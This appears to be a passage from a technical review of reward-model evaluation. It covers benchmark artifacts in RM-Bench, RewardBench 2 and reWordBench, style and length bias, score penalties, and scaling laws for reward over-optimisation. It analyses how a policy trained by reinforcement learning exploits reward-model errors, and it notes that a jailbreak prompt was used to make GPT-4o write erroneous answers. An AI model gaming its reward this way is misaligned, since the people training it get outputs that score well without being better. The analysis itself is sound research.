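RM-Bench uses GPT-4o to write both responses to most prompts and keeps the differences between them small. In the chat section, a jailbreak prompt makes GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. For maths and code, RM-Bench samples several answers, checks them against known solutions and unit tests, and keeps one right and one wrong. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong answer 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong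 answer 4.66.

The harmful prompts are an exception. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, but an uncensored version of Llama wrote the dangerous responses, so authorship still distinguishes the right response from the wrong one in 284 of the 1,327 prompts.

Liu and colleagues also produced every response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Three chosen and three rejected versions make nine comparisons per prompt, which *AdaJudge* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, groups by whether the chosen response has the simpler, the same or the more elaborate style:

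| Chosen response | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A preference for elaborate style raises a reward model's accuracy on easy pairs and lowers it on hard ones. The effect mostly cancels out on normal pairs. But in the chat section, the detailed rejected responses average 406 tokens and the chosen ones 351, so a reward model that scores longer responses higher is at a slight disadvantage on normal pairs too.

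The third benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased prompts from people's real conversations with chatbots. Most items have one correct and three incorrect responses, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest, so guessing gives 25% accuracy instead of the 50% it would give with two responses. Twenty language models and some people wrote the responses.

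Two of its six sections test things that ordinary pairs don't. For the Focus section, a language model slightly rewrote each prompt, and the answers to the rewritten prompts became the rejected responses to the original. These responses may be well written but not properly answer the original prompt, so a scorer that ignores the prompt should do badly.

The Ties section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that gives "red" 5, "green" 2 and "brown" 1 ranks both right answers first, but it fails this part because the right answers are 3 apart and "green" is only 1 above "brown". A penalty that only scaled down the scores would shrink both differences by the same factor, so it would not improve this part of the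 score.

### Why scores fell by 20 points

Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Scores would fall even if developers had not overfitted to the old prompts, because a reward model must now pick the right response out of four instead of two. Suppose the scores of the four responses have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, and the three wrong responses are equally bad. A reward model that orders 95% of pairs correctly would then pick the right response out of four about 88% of the time, and one that orders 90% correctly would do so about 78% of the time. On these assumptions, the format accounts for 7 to 12 of the 20 points.

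The tasks also became harder. One section adds constraints such as answering without the letter "u", and the top-ranked reward model, a Skywork model, is only 66.3% accurate on it. Measuring how much the unseen prompts contributed would require collecting new prompts and building pairs by RewardBench's original method. Researchers have rebuilt other benchmarks this way, including GSM8K's maths problems, and *reWordBench* notes that many models scored lower on the new versions.

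Malik and colleagues also trained many reward models of their own, and these models' scores on the two benchmarks were more closely correlated than those of models from other developers. They see this as a possible sign that outside developers had tuned their models to the first version. That is plausible, since choosing between training runs by RewardBench score would be enough to tune a model this way. But the outside models also differ more from one another in data and design, which could weaken the correlation without any tuning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that higher RewardBench scores among the top models went with worse results after policy training, which is another reason for suspicion.

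Eight of the eighteen best models that Malik and colleagues trained used two passes over the data, although the usual advice is to train for only one. If they tried one and two passes about equally often, a second pass that made no difference would produce roughly this split. A second pass may lead a model to memorise more pairs without making it less accurate on unseen prompts.

### Overlap with the training data

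Developers can tune a reward model to a benchmark even when none of its prompts are in the training data. Direct overlap is a separate problem. Some prompts in the first public release of the Skywork preference data overlapped with RewardBench, and Skywork's developers removed them in v0.2. The largest Skywork reward models from before and after this change scored 75.8% and 75.3% on RewardBench 2, so cleaning the data hardly affected accuracy on other prompts. This comparison doesn't show how much the overlap had raised the earlier model's RewardBench score.

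Overlapping prompts may matter less than overlapping responses, since unfamiliar prompts barely lowered accuracy in the four-way split by Hong and colleagues. An overlap check should therefore search the training corpus for the benchmark's responses as well as its prompts, and list the language models that wrote responses in both datasets.

RM-Bench is exposed to the same problem. Its prompts come from public sets such as AlpacaEval and MATH, and some of its safety prompts come from data used in RewardBench. The prompts in RewardBench 2 were new when Malik and colleagues collected them, but once a benchmark is public, its prompts can end up in training data.

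### Rewriting the benchmark

Editing the benchmark can reveal artifacts it shares with the corpus, which an overlap search can't detect. *reWordBench* transforms RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged, and tests ten leading reward models. Seven of the models output a score, and three are language models that read both responses and name the better one.

The edits exposed an artifact in the benchmark. In every maths pair in RewardBench, the chosen response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the rejected response puts it under an "Answer" heading. A scorer that only looked for the box would get all of these pairs right. One edit swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics.

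These are some of the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the reward model that Hong and colleagues later used as their baseline without a penalty. Each edit applies to only some of the pairs, so the accuracy before the edit varies.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add a random Twitter handle | 92% | 90% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | 91% | 75% |
| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
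| Swap the answer formats in maths | 95% | 73% |
| Add the comment "bad" to every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| Add "bad" to the correct program and "good" to the wrong one | 93% | 22% |

Swapping the formats lowered accuracy to 73%, so this reward model used the box as a cue but relied mostly on other features. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model lost no accuracy after the same edit (94% before, 95% after). An artifact in a benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a particular model relies on it. Such artifacts do affect comparisons between models, though, since the scoring model that was most accurate before an edit lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits.

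Some of these falls in accuracy are more worrying than others. Few users will label their broken code "good", although a policy in training might learn to. The paraphrases are more realistic. They are also informative because the same language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rewrote both responses, which removes much of the original writers' phrasing. A reward model that relied on recognising the stronger writer should therefore become less accurate. Some of the 16-point fall may instead come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, since the researchers checked only a small sample by hand. Having people relabel a few hundred paraphrased pairs would show how often paraphrasing changed which response was better.

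**The remedy.** The researchers also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Their training data had numerical ratings, so the loss for a response $y$ with rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde y$ was

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$. The same second term would work with the Bradley-Terry loss, but a Bradley-Terry model could reduce it just by shrinking its scores, whereas the ratings here fix the scale.

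| RewardBench section | Original pairs, standard | Original pairs, with remedy | Edited pairs, standard | Edited pairs, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The paper highlights that the remedy roughly halved the drop in accuracy between original and edited pairs on Chat Hard, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs, so the drop alone makes the remedy look better than it is. Accuracy on the edited pairs is the better measure. It rose 3 to 4 points in three sections and fell 2 points in Safety, which the training data didn't cover.

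Only a few of the edits resembled the paraphrases used in training, so the gains in those three sections suggest that the remedy also helps with other kinds of edit. On Chat Hard, the drop from paraphrasing itself barely changed (6.6 to 6.4 points), perhaps because paraphrasing blurs the subtle differences between the better and worse responses.

### A higher hard score with the same total

Hong and colleagues tested their score penalty on RM-Bench with 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on the second version of the Skywork data. In the abstract, they report a gain of more than 5% on complex preference tasks, but only the hard pairs show a gain of that size.

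| Penalty weight | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's checkpoint) | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 87.4% | 74.3% | 47.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 85.0% | 73.5% | 52.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

The first row isn't a matched control, but the other three rows show the same trend. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, hard accuracy rose by 7.8 points, easy accuracy fell by 5.5 points, and the total barely changed.

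A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose the margin between the two responses is the sum of a substance gap, which is positive when the reward model judges the content correctly, and a style bonus $w$ for the more elaborate response. The bonus helps the correct answer in easy pairs and the wrong answer in hard ones:

$$\Delta_{\text{easy}} = g + w, \qquad \Delta_{\text{normal}} = g, \qquad \Delta_{\text{hard}} = g - w$$

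In this example, four prompts have substance gaps of 3, 3, 1 and −1. The reward model misjudges the content of the last one. The table gives the margins for a strong and a weak style bonus.

| Substance gap | Easy, $w=2$ | Hard, $w=2$ | Easy, $w=0.5$ | Hard, $w=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
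| **Correct** | **4 of 4** | **2 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

Weakening the style bonus corrects a hard pair that style had reversed and exposes an error in an easy pair that style had hidden. Normal accuracy stays at 3 of 4, so the total stays at 75%. The reward model's judgement of substance is the same with either bonus.

The RM-Bench result fits this pattern. The penalised model lost accuracy on easy pairs, as would a model that had only become noisier. But its accuracy on hard pairs rose to 55.7%, while a noisier model's would have stayed near 50%. The penalised model evidently relies less on style, and this is the best sign so far that a penalty can weaken a known artifact.

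A version of the model with many prompts gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the substance gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the scores in the first row imply an average gap of 0.64 and a style bonus of about 0.62. The scores in the last row imply a gap of 0.60 and a bonus of 0.38, so the bonus fell by almost 40% and the gap fell slightly.

In this version, reducing the bonus without changing the substance gaps should have raised the total by about 1.5 points, because hard pairs gain more than easy pairs lose. The total stayed flat because normal accuracy also fell by 1.5 points. That fall may be noise. RM-Bench weights its four sections equally, and the chat section has only 129 prompts, so the standard error of a single score may be as high as 1.4 points. Either way, these results give no evidence that the reward model judges substance better.

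### Does hard accuracy matter more?

Hong and colleagues answer this objection by citing Liu and colleagues, who report that hard accuracy has the highest correlation with the quality of the trained policy, while easy accuracy has almost none. If so, trading easy accuracy for hard accuracy is worthwhile even when the total stays the same.

RM-Bench gives limited evidence that reward-model accuracy predicts policy performance. Liu and colleagues' main analysis uses four reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and the four policies trained with them. It compares reward-model accuracy with policy performance on maths, code and safety tasks, using hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code. The correlation is 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench scores.

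Those p-values are what 12 data points would give, which matches four reward models and three kinds of task. If the 12 points were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.03 to 0.85, but three results from the same reward model aren't independent. The analysis also doesn't compare hard with easy accuracy, and Hong and colleagues' reply depends on that comparison. A separate chart shows that reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat produced policies whose benchmark results depended less on style, but it covers the same four models.

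A better reason to care about style bias is that a policy can keep making its answers longer and adding formatting as long as that raises its score, whereas the style difference in a benchmark pair is fixed. In the small model above, each unit of style adds 2 points to the score with the strong bonus and 0.5 with the weak one. Both versions have the same benchmark total, but that difference could matter a lot once a policy is trained on the scores.

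Hard accuracy is still a poor target by itself, because a reward model can raise it by penalising elaborate style. With $w=-2$, the toy model gets all four hard pairs and two of the four easy ones right, again scoring 75% overall. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct shows a similar pattern in Liu and colleagues' results. It has the highest hard accuracy of their top 20 models, at 69.4%, but only 57.5% on easy pairs and 67.6% on normal ones. A robust reward model should have similar accuracy on all three kinds of pair, and better judgement of substance should raise normal accuracy.

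### What to ask for before accepting a claim of robustness

The first check is whether the baseline has the same base model, data and training settings as the new method, and whether both were run with several seeds. The choice of base model alone can produce a large gain. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models in maths. For the penalty tested on RM-Bench, the baseline would be a matched run with the penalty's weight set to zero, instead of the borrowed checkpoint.

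Developers should also search the training data for the benchmark's prompts and responses and publish what they find. They should say which benchmark they used to choose the final checkpoint, since this inflates the score on that benchmark.

Averages should be broken down by difficulty. For RM-Bench, this means reporting easy, normal and hard accuracy for each section, because a gain on hard safety pairs could come from recognising the uncensored Llama model's output. Results on meaning-preserving edits should include accuracy on both the edited pairs and the originals, and some of the edits should be of a kind the developers didn't use in training.

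A test on responses from held-out language models is still needed. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models can favour certain writers, and a benchmark whose responses come mostly from GPT-4o can't show whether a reward model favours GPT-4o's style. RewardBench 2 could help, since its responses come from 20 language models. Developers could report accuracy separately for items whose responses all come from models absent from their training corpus. If the gain disappears on those items, the reward model has probably become better at recognising writers from its training corpus.

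## Testing a reward model by training a policy against it

A benchmark tests a reward model on responses collected in advance. Training a policy against the reward model makes high-scoring responses more likely, so a rare scoring error can become common.

Suppose a reward model orders all responses correctly, except that it gives ten extra points to a random one in a thousand. About 0.2% of pairs contain an overrated response, and the error reverses roughly half of them, so accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. None of the benchmarks in the last section could detect a drop that small. But if the same reward model picks the best of 1,000 responses, it will pick an overrated one 63% of the time. In reinforcement learning with a KL weight $\beta$ of 1, if all other responses score about the same, the optimal policy writes overrated responses 96% of the time.

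Training also changes what the policy writes, so the reward model scores text less and less like its corpus. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on accuracy by pairing responses from policy training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. A response counted as unsupported if it contained a token that, according to a language model fitted to the preference corpus, would not occur at that point. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and on 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, which is not far above chance. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. They may also have been closer in quality to the starting model's, which would make those pairs harder to rank and could explain some of the gap.

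### Gold-score curves

Two common ways to optimise against a reward model are best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N responses and leaves the policy's weights fixed, and reinforcement learning, which changes the weights.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the standard way to compare the two. They used a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the gold model and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised against them with both methods, and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the divergence follows from N alone:

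$$\mathrm{KL}_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The table applies this formula to the flawed reward model above. KL divergence is in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of picking a flawed response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | Almost 100% |

A whole best-of-N curve needs only one large pool of responses per prompt. Sort a pool of $S$ responses by reward-model score, lowest first, and let $g_{(i)}$ be the gold score of the response in place $i$. That response is the best in $\binom{i-1}{N-1}$ of the possible subsets of size $N$, so the expected gold score of best-of-N is

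$$\sum_{i=N}^{S} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{S}{N}}\, g_{(i)}$$

This average over all subsets is much less noisy than drawing a few subsets at random.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rises at first and later falls, even though the reward model's own score keeps rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold curves fit

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

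where $a$ describes the initial gain and $b$ the later loss. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the second at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

A falling curve is informative because ordinary random noise in the scores can't produce one. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the score is their sum. Of each extra point of score, the share that is real quality is then

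$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

This share can be small, but it is never negative. A falling gold score therefore means either that the noise has a different distribution, such as one with rare but very large errors, or that the errors depend on what the policy writes. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves towards text unlike the reward model's training data. They give the example of length, which may correlate with quality throughout the training data but not in answers longer than any it contains.

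These curves allow comparisons between reward models but not between optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same change in gold score, so a policy trained to 10 nats is less heavily optimised than best-of-60,000 at the same divergence. The policy being optimised had also written the training pairs, so the curves don't show what happens when a reward model starts out scoring text from an unfamiliar writer, which matters for corpus artifacts.

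Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the peak gain in gold score grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Its experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. On noiseless labels the rule fitted with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99, though for the smallest reward model plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. Under this rule, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds slightly less to the peak gain than going from 3,000 to 30,000.

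Their theory also suggests letting the KL divergence grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. They haven't tested this with a trained policy or with human preferences.

### Policies trained with and without the score penalty

Hong and colleagues ran two policy experiments with their score penalty. Both used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others. They sampled two responses per prompt, set the KL weight to 0.05, and trained for five passes over the prompts.

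In the first experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against the plain and the penalised 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models. This setting is harder than that of Gao and colleagues, because the policy wasn't one of the 17 language models whose responses the reward models had trained on. The gold model was again ArmoRM, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

With the plain reward model, the gold score stalled in the second half of training while the reward model's own score kept rising. With the penalised reward model, both scores kept rising. Near the peak of the curve, over-optimisation looks like a stalled gold score, so this result supports the penalty. But the difference is modest, with both policies' gold scores between about 0.85 and 1.00 on a normalised scale throughout the second half. Hong and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs. They also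 plot the gold score against training time rather than KL divergence, so the graph doesn't show whether the two policies had moved equally far from the initial policy.

In the second experiment, they trained another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against 8-billion-parameter reward models. They evaluated the policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects statistically for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

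| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2,247 |
| Plain reward model | 8.41% | 2,180 |
| Penalised reward model | 9.02% | 1,337 |

The 7% increase in win rate reported in the abstract is relative, and the absolute gain is 0.6 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 9% has a standard error of up to one point, and the difference could easily be chance. Reinforcement learning with either reward model produced most of the improvement over the starting model.

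The advertised 40% reduction in length is relative to the starting model. The reduction is 39% relative to the policy trained with the plain reward model, so the choice of baseline makes little difference. The effect is large and much harder to attribute to chance than the win rate. It is also surprising, because the penalised reward model still did better on RM-Bench when the correct answer had the more elaborate style. One possible explanation is that a small policy's long answers contain more errors and repetition, which a reward model less influenced by style would score lower.

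Shorter answers aren't enough to show that over-optimisation has decreased. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In its experiments, correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse.

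The plain 8-billion-parameter reward model was again the Skywork team's published checkpoint, so the two policies may differ for reasons other than the penalty.

### Score scale and the KL weight

A score penalty can also change policy training just by shrinking the scores. The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of the scores to the KL weight $\beta$, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

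Suppose the starting policy writes two responses equally often and $\beta$ is 1. If their scores differ by 4, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring one $\sigma(4) = 98.2\%$ of the time. If the ranking is the same but the scores differ by 2, that falls to 88.1%. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.60 nats in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

A policy trained against a reward model with a narrower range of scores may over-optimise less because it was optimised less. In that case, an engineer could get the same result from the plain reward model by raising $\beta$.

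Some reinforcement learning algorithms remove this confound:

| Procedure | Does multiplying all scores by a constant change the result? |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | No, because only the order matters |
| GRPO, standard form | No, because it divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation before the KL penalty enters |
| RLOO | Yes, because it subtracts an average but doesn't divide |
| PPO, with advantages standardised after the KL penalty | Yes, because the division rescales scores and penalty together |
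| PPO or RLOO, with scores standardised first | No |

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a widely used algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and normalises their scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If a group has only two responses and their scores differ, the normalised scores are always +1 and −1, however far apart the original scores were. Training then depends only on which response the reward model ranks higher, so using groups of two would be a good way to test whether a penalty has improved the ranking. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation, which lets the scale of the scores confound the comparison again.

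The scale of the reward scores matters much less without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies without one, using the Adam optimiser, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the loss. They therefore expected rescaling the scores to make little or no difference to their results.

Hong and colleagues' listed RLOO settings use the same KL weight for both reward models and do not include score normalisation. The confound is probably small in their first experiment, because the policies' average rewards rose by similar amounts (about 2 points with the plain reward model and 1.75 with the penalised one). In the experiment with 8-billion-parameter reward models, they rose by about 6 points with the plain model and 2 with the penalised one. If the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt also differed by a factor of three, the penalised run effectively had three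 times the KL weight. Matching the plain run would then have required a weight of about 0.017 instead of 0.05.

However, weaker optimisation doesn't easily explain the shorter answers. A policy that moved less far in the same direction should have an average length between the starting model's 2,247 and the 2,180 of the policy trained with the plain reward model. The policy trained with the penalised reward model was far below that range. Weaker optimisation could still explain this if the plain reward model's policy first wrote much shorter answers and then longer ones again, which the average length at each checkpoint would show.

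Training policies with several KL weights for each reward model, then plotting their gold scores against KL divergence, would settle the question. Gao and colleagues found that changing the KL weight only moved a policy along a single curve, so the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. The penalised reward model is better if its policies lie above the plain model's curve, but if they fall on that curve, the score penalty has only weakened optimisation. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may be sensitive to training settings, so the runs should differ only in the reward model and the KL weight.

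A cheaper version needs no policy training. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per prompt from the starting policy and gave response $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

This weighting approximates the optimal policy for any $\beta$. The KL divergence and the weighted average of the gold scores are both easy to compute, so one pool of responses gives the whole curve for each reward model. Someone with the two 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models could use this method to compare them at equal KL divergence.

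The method only reweights responses sampled from the starting policy, and with 8,192 responses the divergence can't exceed 9 nats. The policies in the first experiment reached about 15 nats or more. Reweighting would miss errors on the unfamiliar text that appears late in training, so real training runs should follow a good result.

### Rare, very large errors

One theoretical argument for limiting scores is that a KL penalty may fail completely if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as true quality plus an error and study the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential.

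For example, suppose the probability of an error above $t$ points is $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 points then have a probability of one in a million and average 2,000 points. A policy could write responses with errors this large 0.5% of the time and otherwise behave like the starting policy. Its average score would rise by about 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.04 nats. Even larger and rarer errors would give the same 10 points with less divergence, so this strategy can raise the KL-penalised score however high the KL weight is.

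With a light-tailed error, the same strategy requires a large KL divergence. If the probability of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, raising the average score by 10 points in this way requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed but has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the KL weight approaches zero.

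A bounded score rules out the heavy-tailed case. If scores can only lie between −5 and 5, a policy can raise its average score by at most 0.05 by writing an overrated response 0.5% of the time. A penalty during reward-model training, such as InternLM2's log barrier, doesn't guarantee this, because it limits scores only on the training responses.

There is little evidence so far that reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average response, but the Llama model was very unlikely to write it. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from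 the Llama model, and its average score would be only 0.02 higher.

Llama and Qwen reward models already bound their scores loosely, because they rescale the hidden state before the output layer. At the norms that Hong and colleagues found for their larger Llama model, no score can be much above 92. That limit is too high to be useful when ordinary scores differ by a few points, but it rules out infinitely heavy tails.

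The independence assumption is the weaker part of the theory. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice, and corpus artifacts are a clear example. A reward model that awards points for length makes errors that depend systematically on the response. Even if each error is small, the policy can get worse as its answers get longer, and bounding the scores wouldn't prevent that.

### Scores that are too close together

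Shrinking the scores too far has a cost of its own. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a policy learns slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses it is likely to write. They call the relevant quantity reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Their theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

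$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Accuracy doesn't appear in this bound. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor choice for training if the rewards it gives to the policy's usual responses differ only slightly. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a much less accurate one. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, some policies did better with an imperfect reward model than with the true reward when the imperfect model's rewards had higher variance.

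Multiplying all scores by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. If a penalty made scores three times smaller, as may have happened in the 8-billion-parameter experiment, the variance would be nine times smaller and the lower bound on training time would roughly double. Razin and colleagues removed this effect in their experiments by normalising the scores, so that variance measured how well a reward model separated responses and not just the scale of its scores.

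Normalisation across the whole dataset doesn't help if the scores are close together only for certain prompts or for one policy's responses. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, as GRPO does, enlarges these small differences along with any noise in them. A reward model that separates one policy's responses well may barely separate another's. Before training, an engineer can sample about ten responses from the policy's starting model for each of several hundred prompts, score them with the plain and penalised reward models, and compare the spread of normalised scores within prompts. If the penalised model's spread is still much smaller, the penalty has shrunk score differences that this policy needs for training.

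### Bounding the reward during policy training

An engineer can leave the reward model alone and limit its scores when the policy trains on them. This bounds the reward for all text, including text unlike anything in the preference corpus. A natural choice is a sigmoid of the lead over a reference answer to the same prompt:

$$\rho(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward $\rho$ is the probability that a rater prefers the response to the reference answer, so it lies between 0 and 1. The prompt's arbitrary constant cancels when the reference answer's score is subtracted from the response's. A response that scores 2 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one that scores 6 points above gets 0.998, so the last four points add only 0.12.

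The protection this gives depends on the KL weight. If rewards lie in a range of width $B$, the optimal policy can make a response at most $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it was at the start. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the limit is a factor of 148, so a response the starting policy wrote once in a million stays rare. With $\beta = 0.05$, the weight Hong and colleagues used, the factor is almost 500 million. At that weight, a bound of ±5 on the raw scores would give no practical limit. Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, which may protect the policy more than the bound does.

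The sigmoid has to apply to each response's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the average score instead doesn't solve the problem, because a few enormous errors can still raise the average with almost no increase in KL divergence.

Bounding the reward with a sigmoid weakens the incentive to exploit an artifact but doesn't remove it. For a word counter that awards 0.85 points per hundred words, the first hundred words beyond the reference answer raise the bounded reward from 0.50 to 0.70, while going from 600 extra words to 700 raises it by only about 0.003. The policy would still learn to write longer answers, but it would have little reason to make them extremely long. Best-of-N would pick the same response with or without the sigmoid, because the sigmoid doesn't change the order of the responses.

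The flat part of the sigmoid also lowers reward variance. Once most responses beat the reference by five or six points, their rewards are between 0.993 and 0.998, and the policy has little left to learn from. Replacing the reference with a better answer during training moves the scores back to the steep part of the curve.

Dai and colleagues restrict which tokens the policy can use rather than how much reward it can get. Their reward model keeps its original output layer, which is trained to predict the next token in the preference corpus. During reinforcement learning, tokens that are unsupported according to this layer's predictions receive the lowest possible value, and supported tokens keep their ordinary values. In theory, the policy then converges to the best one that uses only supported tokens. Because a language model's predicted probabilities are never exactly zero, an implementation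 needs a threshold for support, which determines how much new text the policy can explore.

They report that this prevents over-optimisation better than the alternatives they tested. It addresses errors on unfamiliar text, where their reward model was only 58% accurate. It would do much less about an artifact that is common in the corpus, because a long answer with headings and lists consists entirely of supported tokens. A policy that copies the style of the corpus's most successful language model would also stay well within the permitted region.
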